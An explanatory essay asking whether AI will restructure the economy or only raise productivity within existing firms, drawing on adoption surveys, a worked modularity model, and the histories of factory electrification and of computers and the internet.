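# Does AI Restructure the Economy or Raise Productivity Within It?

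## The question, and how to tell the two outcomes apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human judgement, such as reading documents, writing text or code, and answering customers. Businesses have adopted it quickly since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that converses in ordinary language. Some economists expect existing firms to produce somewhat more with the people they have. Others expect AI to change which firms exist, who works, who earns and how fast the economy grows.

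Suppose a car insurer employs 1,000 people to handle claims. They read accident reports, check them against the policy, look at photographs of the damage, estimate repairs and talk to drivers. The insurer buys an AI system that does the reading and drafts the letters, and a claim that took two hours of work now takes an hour and a half. Drivers get their money sooner and the insurer saves money. It still competes with the same rivals, employs claims handlers (though perhaps somewhat fewer), and spends roughly the same share of its income on wages.

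In a second hypothetical version of this market, the biggest sellers are companies that did not exist in 2025, or carmakers that include insurance in the price of the car. Software settles nearly every claim within minutes, and a few dozen people handle disputes. The money that once paid claims handlers goes to shareholders and AI suppliers. Output per hour rises in both versions, so we cannot tell them apart from a productivity figure alone.

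### Five signs of restructuring

A productivity gain within existing structures means that output per hour rises while the leading firms, the kinds of work and the division of income stay roughly the same. Restructuring means a lasting change in at least one of the five things below.

| Lasting change in | What to measure | How it would look in car insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms exist and lead | Concentration, meaning the share of an industry's sales made by its largest firms, along with the names of those firms | Newcomers among the ten largest insurers |
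| What firms do themselves and what they buy | Spending on outside services as a share of a firm's costs | Insurers pay another company a fee for each claim it settles |
| What work people do | Each occupation's share of employment | Claims handlers become a rare occupation |
| How income is split between labour and capital | The labour share, meaning the fraction of national income paid to workers | Profits grow much faster than the wage bill |
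| The public institutions that depend on wages | Taxes on wages as a share of government revenue | The insurer's payroll brings in less tax |

The firms' names matter in the top row because ten firms in one decade can hold the same share of sales as ten entirely different firms in another. The word "lasting" matters too, because a surge in one month is not enough to show a restructuring. In May 2026 US employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts, about 40% of that month's total. By October the count had fallen to 1,265, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, whose figures Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

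The signs may not change together. New firms could take over an industry while workers kept their share of its income. Public institutions would probably change last. In the United States, for example, a tax on wages funds most of the public pension system, and revenue from that tax falls as a share of national income only after wages do.

There is reason to expect movement among firms in particular, at least if AI becomes very capable. An established company has to rebuild its processes while it runs them, and the people who could do the rebuilding are often the ones it needs for today's work. A new company can design its processes around AI from the start. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) makes this argument and another about what firms buy. Companies have been wary of contracting with each other partly because a partner might learn their methods. If AI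 can work out those methods anyway, secrecy is no longer much of a reason to keep work in-house. The paper offers both points as questions for research, and neither is yet a finding.

### How a gain can turn into a restructuring

Productivity gains within an economy can also lead to its restructuring. In the early nineteenth century most working Americans worked on farms, and today only a very small share do. Many machines contributed to this shift. A reaper or a tractor let a family harvest more in a day, while the farm kept the same land, crop and owner. But because people eat only so much, households spent more of their income on other things as food became cheaper, and the children of farm workers took jobs in the factories, shops and offices that supplied those things.

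How far workers move depends on how much more buyers purchase when the price falls. If each claim takes a quarter less time and the number of claims does not change, the insurer needs about 750 handlers instead of 1,000. It would need a third more claims to keep all 1,000 busy, and making claims cheaper to settle does not cause drivers to have more accidents. In a trade where a lower price brings in many new customers, the same improvement could leave employment unchanged or raise it.

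Farming would have shown few of the five signs in the first years after any particular machine arrived, so their absence in 2026, a few years after ChatGPT's release, is only weak evidence about AI's effects over the next few decades.

### Tasks and productivity

Economists who study this usually start by dividing a job into tasks, such as reviewing a contract. The job's exposure is the share of those tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. If AI could help with three of a claims handler's five tasks, the job is 60% exposed, even if the insurer has never bought AI. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, repeats a warning from Yin, Vu and Persico that exposure scores depend heavily on the assumptions behind them.

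Automation means AI doing a task in place of a person, and augmentation means AI helping a person do it. Either can lead to restructuring or to modest gains. Chatterji and colleagues point out that automating part of a job can raise demand for the rest of it, while augmentation can let one worker replace several colleagues if demand for the product does not rise. The car insurer with 750 handlers is a case of augmentation.

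Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In the insurer's claims department it rises by a third, since the same hours now settle four claims where they settled three. It can rise for two quite different reasons. One is capital deepening, growth in the amount of capital (machines, buildings, software) per hour worked. The other is total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists write output as

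Y = A × F(K, L)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. In terms of growth rates, and leaving aside changes in workers' skills, this gives approximately

growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

Suppose capital earns 40% of income, capital per hour grows by 2% a year, and labour productivity also grows by 2%. Capital deepening then accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the growth and TFP for the other 1.2. Statisticians calculate TFP indirectly, as the growth left over after they subtract the part they can attribute to added inputs.

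Chatterji and colleagues treat AI as a new input that firms rent, much as they rent machinery, and that may also raise A by helping firms find better methods. The distinction between adding an input and raising A matters now because firms are buying so much equipment. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists put US investment in AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. Investment on that scale can raise output per hour even if firms have not found better ways to work.

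### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

Most inventions raise productivity growth only until everyone who wants them has them. A few raise it for much longer. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, called these general-purpose technologies, a term economists still use, and listed three features. Such technologies are pervasive, meaning that many industries use them as inputs; they have inherent room for technical improvement; and they make research and development more productive in the industries that use them, so each advance in the core technology leads to further inventions elsewhere. Their examples were the steam engine, the electric motor, and semiconductors and computers.

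Baily and colleagues checked generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, against this list. Its use is spreading across industries, though unevenly. As examples of further inventions, they cite programming assistants and agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, such as filing a patient's insurance claim. Improvement is the easiest feature to document. A $299 graphics chip from 2024 does about fifty times as much arithmetic per second as a $349 chip from 2007. They also think generative AI makes research cheaper, which would prolong its effect on growth. Their doubts are about reorganisation. Firms that were digital from their founding adopted earlier kinds of AI most readily, and it is an open question whether other firms will rebuild their work around generative AI.

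Bresnahan himself was more reserved in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), where GPT means general-purpose technology. He observed that AI's early commercial uses were narrow, very profitable, and confined to settings where no business had to be digitised first. Spreading AI across many sectors would take further innovations, and all the routes he examined required digitising businesses. Generative AI has advanced a good deal since then, but his argument has dated less than a judgment of the models would have, because it concerns the firms that have to adopt them.

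So AI qualifies or comes close, depending on how much weight one gives to reorganisation that hasn't happened yet. But the label doesn't settle the main dispute, because people who expect AI to be ordinary accept it as readily as people who expect a boom.

### Who expects what

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects small gains, and has estimated that AI would add less than 1% to total factor productivity over ten years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect large but slow change, and call AI a "normal technology" like electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*).

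Baily and colleagues are among the more cautious of those who foresee a productivity boom. They expect a "noteworthy" rise in labour productivity and say that its size and timing could vary widely. Several leaders of AI companies expect wholesale transformation. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes of a "datacenter full of geniuses". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has estimated a 60% chance that AI will be improving itself by 2028, a figure Thompson also reports.

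### How many businesses use AI

In late 2026, 25.0% of US businesses use AI, and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using AI is above 60%. Lichtenberg relays these figures from Goldman Sachs, and they come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks on a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses. In early May, 19.8% of businesses nationally and 33.9% of those in finance and insurance used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October, about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 23% of those with fewer than ten, according to averages that Willison (2026) calculated for *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

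The series has a break in November 2025, when the Bureau changed its question. Until then it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". An insurer whose staff used AI only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the older question and yes to the newer one. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and that the new wording raised it to about 18%. In manufacturing the reported rate more than doubled. Since 19 October 2026 the Bureau, following an executive order, has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the older name was artificial intelligence. The 25.0% figure very probably comes from that version of the question, and nobody yet knows whether the new name changes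 the answers.

Other surveys give far higher rates for about the same time. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three of them. The table adds Census data that Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) reweighted in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and a figure from the consultancy McKinsey that Baily and colleagues cite.

| Survey, around the end of 2025 | What the percentage counts | Result |
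|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose employer uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | Firms in a sample with many large corporations | 88% |

Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts. If an economy had 99 firms with five employees each and one firm with 1,000, and only the largest firm used AI, then 1% of firms would use AI, but 67% of workers would have an employer that does. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers.

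Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the main cause of the gaps, but the reweighted Census figure suggests that they explain less than that. Weighting by employment raises the Census result from 18% to 32%, still 46 percentage points below the 78% in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which is also weighted by employment. Allen lists other possible causes. The Census Bureau's question was deliberately strict at first, and firms may still take it to mean substantial use. The Survey of Business Uncertainty goes to senior executives, who may know more about their companies but may also feel some pressure to report using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey for the American part of a study of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and puts the share of firms using AI across all four at 69%.

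Payment records avoid the problem of who answers a survey. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. But that count covers only Ramp's customers, and it leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software.

The Census figure is the best available estimate of the share of American businesses that use AI, because its sample resembles the actual population of firms. But it counts an insurer where one clerk drafts emails with AI the same as one where software settles every claim. How often workers use AI gives some idea of how deeply businesses use it. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 12% had used it every day of the previous week.

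## Electric motors in American factories, 1880s to 1920s

In 1910, an American factory that used electricity might have had one large motor in the basement, turning the same shafts that a steam engine had turned before, or a motor on each machine and a floor plan that would not have worked with a steam engine. Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, but the second arrangement did not become usual until after the First World War, and output per hour rose sharply only in the 1920s. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite this history.

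### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine. In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the energy analyst Warren Devine reconstructed this arrangement and what replaced it, largely from engineers' reports of the time. The engine turned an iron or steel shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts linked this "line shaft" to shorter shafts beside it, and more belts ran from those down to the machines. Other belts went up through holes in the ceiling to drive the next floor. A worker started a machine by pulling a lever that moved its belt onto a turning pulley.

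Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

The first factories to adopt electric motors replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement, next to the steam engines they replaced, and belted them to the existing shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill now had cheap power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed as it was. This was a point solution, a technology inserted into one step of a process that otherwise stays the same.

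In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use group drive, in which machines were divided into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. A manager could now stop one department while the others ran, or run one at night without turning every shaft in the building. The groups could also face in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft. Coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%. Many owners also paid less for fire insurance, because floors and walls no longer needed holes that could let a fire spread.

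The last step was unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Factories could now arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), the economic historians David and Wright add that factories could spread out on a single storey, with lighter walls that no longer had to support heavy shafting. Travelling cranes could reach any part of the floor once the ceiling was clear. A fault stopped one machine instead of a roomful, and a growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts. A factory rebuilt this way is a system solution, a redesign of the connected steps around a new technology.

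Savings on power were a small part of the benefit. Fuel or electricity made up about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so even free power would have lowered costs by 3% at most. The effect on output was much larger, at least in the factories engineers discussed. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was summarising what manufacturers had told engineering societies, and owners with disappointing results had less reason to report them.

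The earlier change from water wheels to steam engines had brought no comparable reorganisation. Steam gave owners more choice about where to build and freed them from seasonal water shortages, but Devine points out that they kept distributing power within the factory the same way.

### Why it took four decades

The table shows how much of the horsepower installed to drive machinery came from each source. The figures are from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

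| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 13% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 7% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 3% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 1% |

These shares overstate how much factories had changed, because they include a motor in a Connecticut basement along with motors on individual machines. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while the machines in a group rarely all ran at full load at once. Some of the increase after 1919 is therefore extra motor capacity doing the same work.

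The supply of electricity was one cause of the delay. In 1909 manufacturers still generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity, often with steam. Steam turbines and alternating current then made large power stations much cheaper, and by 1919 manufacturers bought the electricity for 57% of their motor capacity. David and Wright think electrification sped up substantially only after 1914–17, when utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms.

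But they attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the factories that already existed. A steam-powered factory in good repair was still worth running, and its owner would have lost money by replacing it. So owners added motors to the old equipment, and the full benefits came only with new buildings. Many firms built new plants in the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

The machines were also slow to change. Toolmakers had designed them to run from belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

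Factory owners had practical reasons to keep group drive, in which one motor ran several machines. The extra motors needed to drive each machine separately cost money, and machines suited to them were often not yet on sale. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric, which sold motors, still recommended group drive for many uses.

### How much of the 1920s surge came from motors

David and Wright found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1%. According to the historical series that Devine uses, output per hour rose by 72% over the decade, compared with 12% in the decade before. Capital per hour rose by only about 13%, which is too little to explain much of the gain. Output per unit of capital also rose, after falling by half over the previous forty years.

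David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, linked about half of the roughly 5-percentage-point acceleration in annual total factor productivity growth to the growth of electric motors. David and Wright found faster productivity growth in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a string of unrelated inventions. Output per unit of capital also tended to rise most in the industries that electrified most.

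The labour market also changed for every industry at once. More than a million Europeans a year had come to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this migration and new laws then ended it. By the early 1920s the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices in general, was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to choose workers more carefully, keep them longer and waste less of their time. David and Wright treat the surge as the joint result of electrification and this change in the labour market. Because both affected industry broadly, we cannot use the breadth of the surge to separate their effects.

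Britain and Japan provide a partial test because they had not depended on mass immigration. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) compares them with the United States and Germany. Growth in output per hour in British manufacturing rose from 1.5% a year in 1913–29 to 2.5% in 1929–37. In Japan it rose from 0.9% in 1896–1927 to 3.1% in 1927–38. Both countries electrified their factories later than the United States, and their productivity accelerated later too. Germany did not fit the pattern. Its growth of 2.8% a year in 1925–38 was about the same as in its best periods before the war, and Ristuccia and Solomou think the damage from the war years was too great for a lasting acceleration.

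The same study gives a reason to doubt the size of the American surge. After allowing for long swings in growth, Ristuccia and Solomou put the lasting acceleration in US labour productivity at only about 1 percentage point a year. Most of it came between 1906 and 1924, so it began while unit drive was still uncommon. David and Wright, however, estimate that trend growth in labour productivity rose from 1.5% a year before the war to 5.1% in the 1920s, and they do not think the business cycle can explain the increase.

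Electrification very probably caused a substantial part of the acceleration. David's estimate of one half is plausible, but other researchers think a boom explains a good deal of the measured acceleration.

### Which of the five signs moved

The clearest change was in what firms did themselves and what they bought. Factories that had made their own power began buying it from utilities, which after about 1914 had more generating capacity than all other industrial establishments combined. But the Ford Motor Company brought other parts of its supply chain in-house. In the early 1920s it took over mines, forests, glassworks and ships, and cut the time from ore to finished car from 14 days to 3.4.

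A small number of large companies run by salaried managers also came to dominate major industries between the First World War and 1950, according to the historian Alfred Chandler, whom Devine cites. Motors may have had little to do with this. Chandler traced the companies' rise to wider markets and more complicated production in the late nineteenth century, before most factories had motors. Electricity also helped small manufacturers. Many had rented space in large buildings that supplied power through a turning shaft, and they could now buy their own power.

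The productivity studies above cover whole industries and countries, so they cannot show how electrification affected plant size, the number of workers per plant or the concentration of sales. Measuring those effects would require comparing plants that electrified with similar plants that did not.

Plants without shafts no longer needed workers to tighten belts or fill thousands of drip oilers, and fewer people moved materials between machines. Manufacturers produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919 with about 5% fewer hours of work. These figures do not show which occupations grew or shrank.

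There is no clear evidence that the split of income between labour and capital changed in this period. Wages rose a great deal, but so did output per hour, and labour's share depends on which rose faster. The effect on public institutions that depend on wages can hardly be tested, because the United States did not begin funding pensions with a payroll tax until the 1930s.

### A model of two connected departments

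Electric motors in the basement gave disappointing results because the rest of the factory stayed the same. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) presents a small mathematical model of how something similar could happen with AI. In the model, one part of an organisation uses AI to learn which action is correct, and a second part has to match that action without seeing it.

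Suppose that at the same car insurer, assessors decide which repair a damaged car needs, and a booking department reserves the garage and the parts. The assessors cannot see under the bodywork, so they always order the standard repair, which is right for 60% of cars. The booking department knows this and always books the standard repair, so its bookings always match the orders.

Now the insurer gives the assessors an AI system that identifies the right repair for every car. Their decisions become better but less predictable, because 40% of orders are now for something other than the standard repair. If nobody tells the booking department, it will keep booking standard repairs, and 40% of its bookings will be wrong.

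How much the insurer gains depends on how modular it is, meaning how much value each department's work keeps when the other department makes a mistake. In a fully modular insurer, a correct order is useful even if the booking is wrong, because the driver can take the order to another garage. A booking that matches the order is useful even if the order is wrong, because the car comes back sooner. A fully non-modular insurer promises customers a finished repair and earns nothing from a claim unless both departments get it right.

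The model uses these quantities:

- ρ is the share of cases in which the default action is right.
- α is the value of a correct order on its own.
- γ is the value of a booking that matches the order.
- β is the value of getting both right in a non-modular organisation, and is larger than α + γ.
- m is the degree of modularity, from 0 to 1.
- c is the cost of sending the booking department a message.

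The average value of a claim is then

without AI: m(ρα + γ) + (1 − m)ρβ

with AI for the assessors only: m(α + ργ) + (1 − m)ρβ

with AI and messages: m(α + γ) + (1 − m)β − (1 − ρ)c

The assessors need to send a message only when they order something other than the standard repair, so c is multiplied by 1 − ρ. Suppose that α is $100, γ is $60, β is $200 and a message costs $10.

| Average value of a claim | Fully modular insurer (m = 1) | Fully non-modular insurer (m = 0) |
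|---|---|---|
| No AI | $120 | $120 |
| AI for the assessors only | $136 | $120 |
| AI and messages to the booking department | $156 | $196 |

In the modular insurer, better orders add $40 per claim and mismatched bookings subtract $24, for a net gain of $16. The non-modular insurer gains nothing from AI alone, because both departments still make the right choice only when the car needs the standard repair. Once its departments can communicate, the non-modular insurer gains $76 and overtakes the modular one, which can never earn more than $160 from a claim.

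Giving AI to the modular insurer's assessors can even lower the value of a claim. If a matching booking were worth $100 and a correct order only $60, the value would fall from $136 to $120. Without messages, AI raises that value only if α is greater than γ.

Agrawal and colleagues take their examples from retail. Amazon can change what it recommends without changing much else, because a customer may well buy a product that is in stock even if it isn't the ideal match. Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes and posts them to customers, gains little from having the right stock if it sends the wrong item. The published version, *Artificial intelligence adoption and system-wide change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024), discusses interdependent decisions instead of modularity and reaches the same conclusions.

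The model leaves out most of what made factories slow to change. In it, the AI is always right, every message arrives, and redesigning the insurer costs $10 a message. A real insurer would have to buy software, retrain people and probably run two systems at once for a while. Such spending can make measured productivity fall before it rises, a pattern called the productivity J-curve, which the next section explains. So the model gives a good reason why a point solution may achieve little, but it cannot predict how many years a system solution will take.

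### Will AI take as long?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on their joint work, divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People then adopt the products, and firms have to change their organisation and business model. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan uses factory electrification to illustrate the limit on diffusion.

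A common objection to comparing AI with electric motors is that AI does not need new power lines. A factory owner in 1890 often had to build a generator or wait for a utility, while an office in 2023 already had computers and an internet connection. The early figures support this objection. In late 1886, three years after the first factory motor, 250 motors of the leading make were running in American cities. Motors took until 1909, about 26 years after their first use in a factory, to reach a quarter of factory horsepower, while AI reached a quarter of US businesses within about four years of ChatGPT's release. This comparison overstates AI's lead, because the Census figure for AI use includes businesses that barely use it, while horsepower measures how much of the machinery depends on motors.

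Narayanan replies that people can adopt a tool quickly and still use it very little. The slides report that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Those estimates are from an early stage of adoption, but even in late 2025, far fewer workers used generative AI every day than used it at all.

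AI also improves much faster than motors did. Narayanan argues that this matters less than it seems to, because a model can do well on a test without being reliable at work. A model that passes the bar exam, for example, may still be unreliable at legal work, which does not consist of answering exam questions. In another example, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan does not attribute this to anything radiologists have been shown to do better than AI.

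Another claim in the slides has held up less well. Narayanan argued that AI had learned what it could from the internet and would now have to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades, so slow adoption would also slow invention. But language models kept improving quickly through 2026, while most businesses still did not use them. The argument about organisations does not depend on this claim and is stronger without it.

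The strongest objection is that AI can help with the redesign. Electric motors could not help plan a factory's layout, but AI can write the software that connects two departments, and during 2026 engineers used AI agents to rewrite very large programs in days or months. In the model above, this lowers c. Agrawal and colleagues themselves observe that AI predictions are easier to pass on than human ones.

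But factory owners also had help with redesign. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. Utilities like it still had more success with firms putting up new buildings than with firms that already had their own generators, since free help did not make it worthwhile to scrap a working factory. Narayanan adds that some changes require new laws, institutions and norms. An AI system might design a better claims process in an afternoon, but the insurer would still have to agree terms with its garages and satisfy its regulator.

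Connected tasks, contracts and regulation, which helped cause the forty-year delay, also apply to AI. Other causes apply only weakly. Expensive power from small local generators has no close equivalent for a business that rents AI over the internet, and few offices have as much money tied up in their layout as a steam-powered mill did. A repeat of the full forty years is therefore unlikely, although one historical case is not enough to estimate how much shorter the delay will be. Its length may depend largely on new firms. In the 1920s the gains came quickly once companies were building new plants, and a new insurer designed around AI would not have to wait for old systems to wear out.

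Narayanan predicts that most tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control, and compares this to how the industrial revolution redefined work. That would be a very large change in the work people do, and it would count as restructuring even if it happened slowly. His disagreement with those who expect AI to transform the economy soon is therefore mainly about timing.

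## Computers and the internet, 1970s to 2010s

Computers took even longer than electric motors to raise national productivity. Baily and colleagues point out that engineers had built transistors and worked out the basic design of the computer by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge that economists attribute to information technology came some fifty years later. The surge lasted about a decade. Over roughly the same period, large companies took a growing share of sales in many American industries and workers' share of income fell. Neither change reversed when productivity growth slowed again.

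### The Solow paradox and the boom

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Solow had worked out the standard method of calculating TFP thirty years earlier. Firms had been buying computers for decades, yet since 1973 output per hour in American business had grown at about half its earlier postwar rate. Economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

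Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed proposed explanations for the paradox. One was that information-processing equipment, though widely used, was still too small a part of the capital stock to add much to growth. For example, if computers earn 1% of national income and the stock of them grows by 20% a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

Growth picked up around 1995. The first two rows of this table come from Baily and Montalbano (2016), and the third is the difference between them.

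| Average growth per year, US private business | 1973–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| TFP | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Remainder (more capital per hour, more skilled workers) | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Total factor productivity accounts for three-quarters of the acceleration. By 2004, nine years of faster growth had left output per hour about 15% higher than it would have been at the old rate. The economy kept that gain when growth slowed, but the gain stopped increasing.

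People living through the boom could not be sure it had begun. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a statistical model to data only up to 1997. The estimated probability of a high-growth period rises, but the result is inconclusive, much as it is for the years since 2022.

Three industries accounted for about half of TFP growth between 1997 and 2005. Makers of computers and electronics contributed 0.45 percentage points a year, retailers 0.22 and wholesalers 0.18. The computer makers' contribution came from producing computers and did not depend on how well anyone used them. Statisticians adjust prices for quality, so a factory that makes a chip twice as powerful at the same price doubles its measured output.

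Retailers and wholesalers gained by using computers. Stores adopted barcode scanners, faster card payments and software that tracked stock. But Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s*, found that existing stores improved little. Virtually all the decade's growth in retail productivity came from new stores replacing much less productive ones that closed. The new stores often belonged to national chains, and the ones that closed were often a firm's only store. So a good part of the boom came from some firms replacing others.

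Some of the boom had little to do with technology. Capital per hour grew faster after 1997 mainly because hours grew more slowly, through the recession of 2001 and the weak hiring that followed.

### Why growth slowed again

Growth in output per hour fell every year from 4.3% in 2002 to 1.1% in 2006, so the slowdown began before the financial crisis. The industries that had contributed most to the boom also contributed most to the slowdown. After 2005 the computer makers' contribution to TFP growth dropped to 0.10 percentage points a year, and those of retailers and wholesalers fell to slightly below zero. These three declines equal about two-thirds of the net fall in TFP growth, although most other industries had smaller declines.

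Judging by the retail figures, one reason the boom ended may be that a chain can replace an inefficient shop only once and must then find another way to improve. The economists Robert Gordon and John Fernald take a similar but broader view. They regard slow growth as normal since the early 1970s and the boom as the exception, because they think computers did less for the economy than electricity and the combustion engine had done.

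Two studies found evidence against the possibility that productivity growth never slowed and statisticians simply failed to count the benefits of free online services and better devices. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found large errors in the measured prices of computers and software, but these errors also existed during the boom. Because the United States made more of its own computers during the boom, correcting the figures for both periods makes the slowdown slightly larger. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2017) found that growth had slowed in dozens of countries and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much information technology each country made or used.

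### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) suggested that a different measurement error could help explain both the original paradox and the later slowdown. A general-purpose technology needs complementary investments in training, data and redesigned work. Firms use workers' time to make these investments, but national accounts mostly do not count the result as output.

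Suppose 100 workers make 100 units per period. Their firm buys new software, and for one period 6 of them stop making units to redesign the work around it. They write new procedures, tidy the data and train their colleagues. In the next period the 6 return to production, and the 100 workers together make 108 units.

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making units | 100 | 94 | 100 |
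| Workers redesigning the work | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Measured output | 100 | 94 | 108 |
| Output including the redesign, valued at its cost | 100 | 100 | 108 |

Measured output falls by 6%, from 100 to 94, and then rises by 15%, to 108. The true gain is 8%, because the firm still produced 100 units' worth of goods and improvements in the middle period, but the statistics left out the improvements. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

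Measured TFP has a further error in the last period. Some of the 8 extra units are a return on the redesign, just as some of a factory's output is a return on its machines. Statisticians who have no record of the redesign cannot subtract its contribution, so they attribute all 8 units to higher TFP.

The error in growth rates comes from changes in hidden investment. If the firm always kept 6 of its 100 workers on redesign, its measured output would always be too low, but its growth rate would be about right. The J-curve therefore matters most when firms begin or finish adopting a technology.

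According to Wells (2026) in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Brynjolfsson argues from past patterns that firms are likely to spend $9 or $10 on intangibles for every $1 they spend on tangible technology. Company accounts don't show this figure, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from stock prices. For example, if each $1 of software a company owns is associated with $3 of market value, their method attributes the other $2 to the training and procedures that came with the software, and to the cost of putting it all in place.

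With this adjustment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Adjusted TFP grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than official TFP over that period, while official TFP growth slowed by 1.2 points. Hidden investment in computers and software probably explains only a modest part of the slowdown.

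Stock prices are also an uncertain guide to hidden investment, because the model assumes that firms are competitive. Investors will pay extra for a company that can charge more than a competitive price, and the method would count that advantage as a hidden asset. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average markup of US firms' prices over their marginal costs rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Other economists dispute the size of that rise, but even a much smaller one would inflate the estimate of hidden investment.

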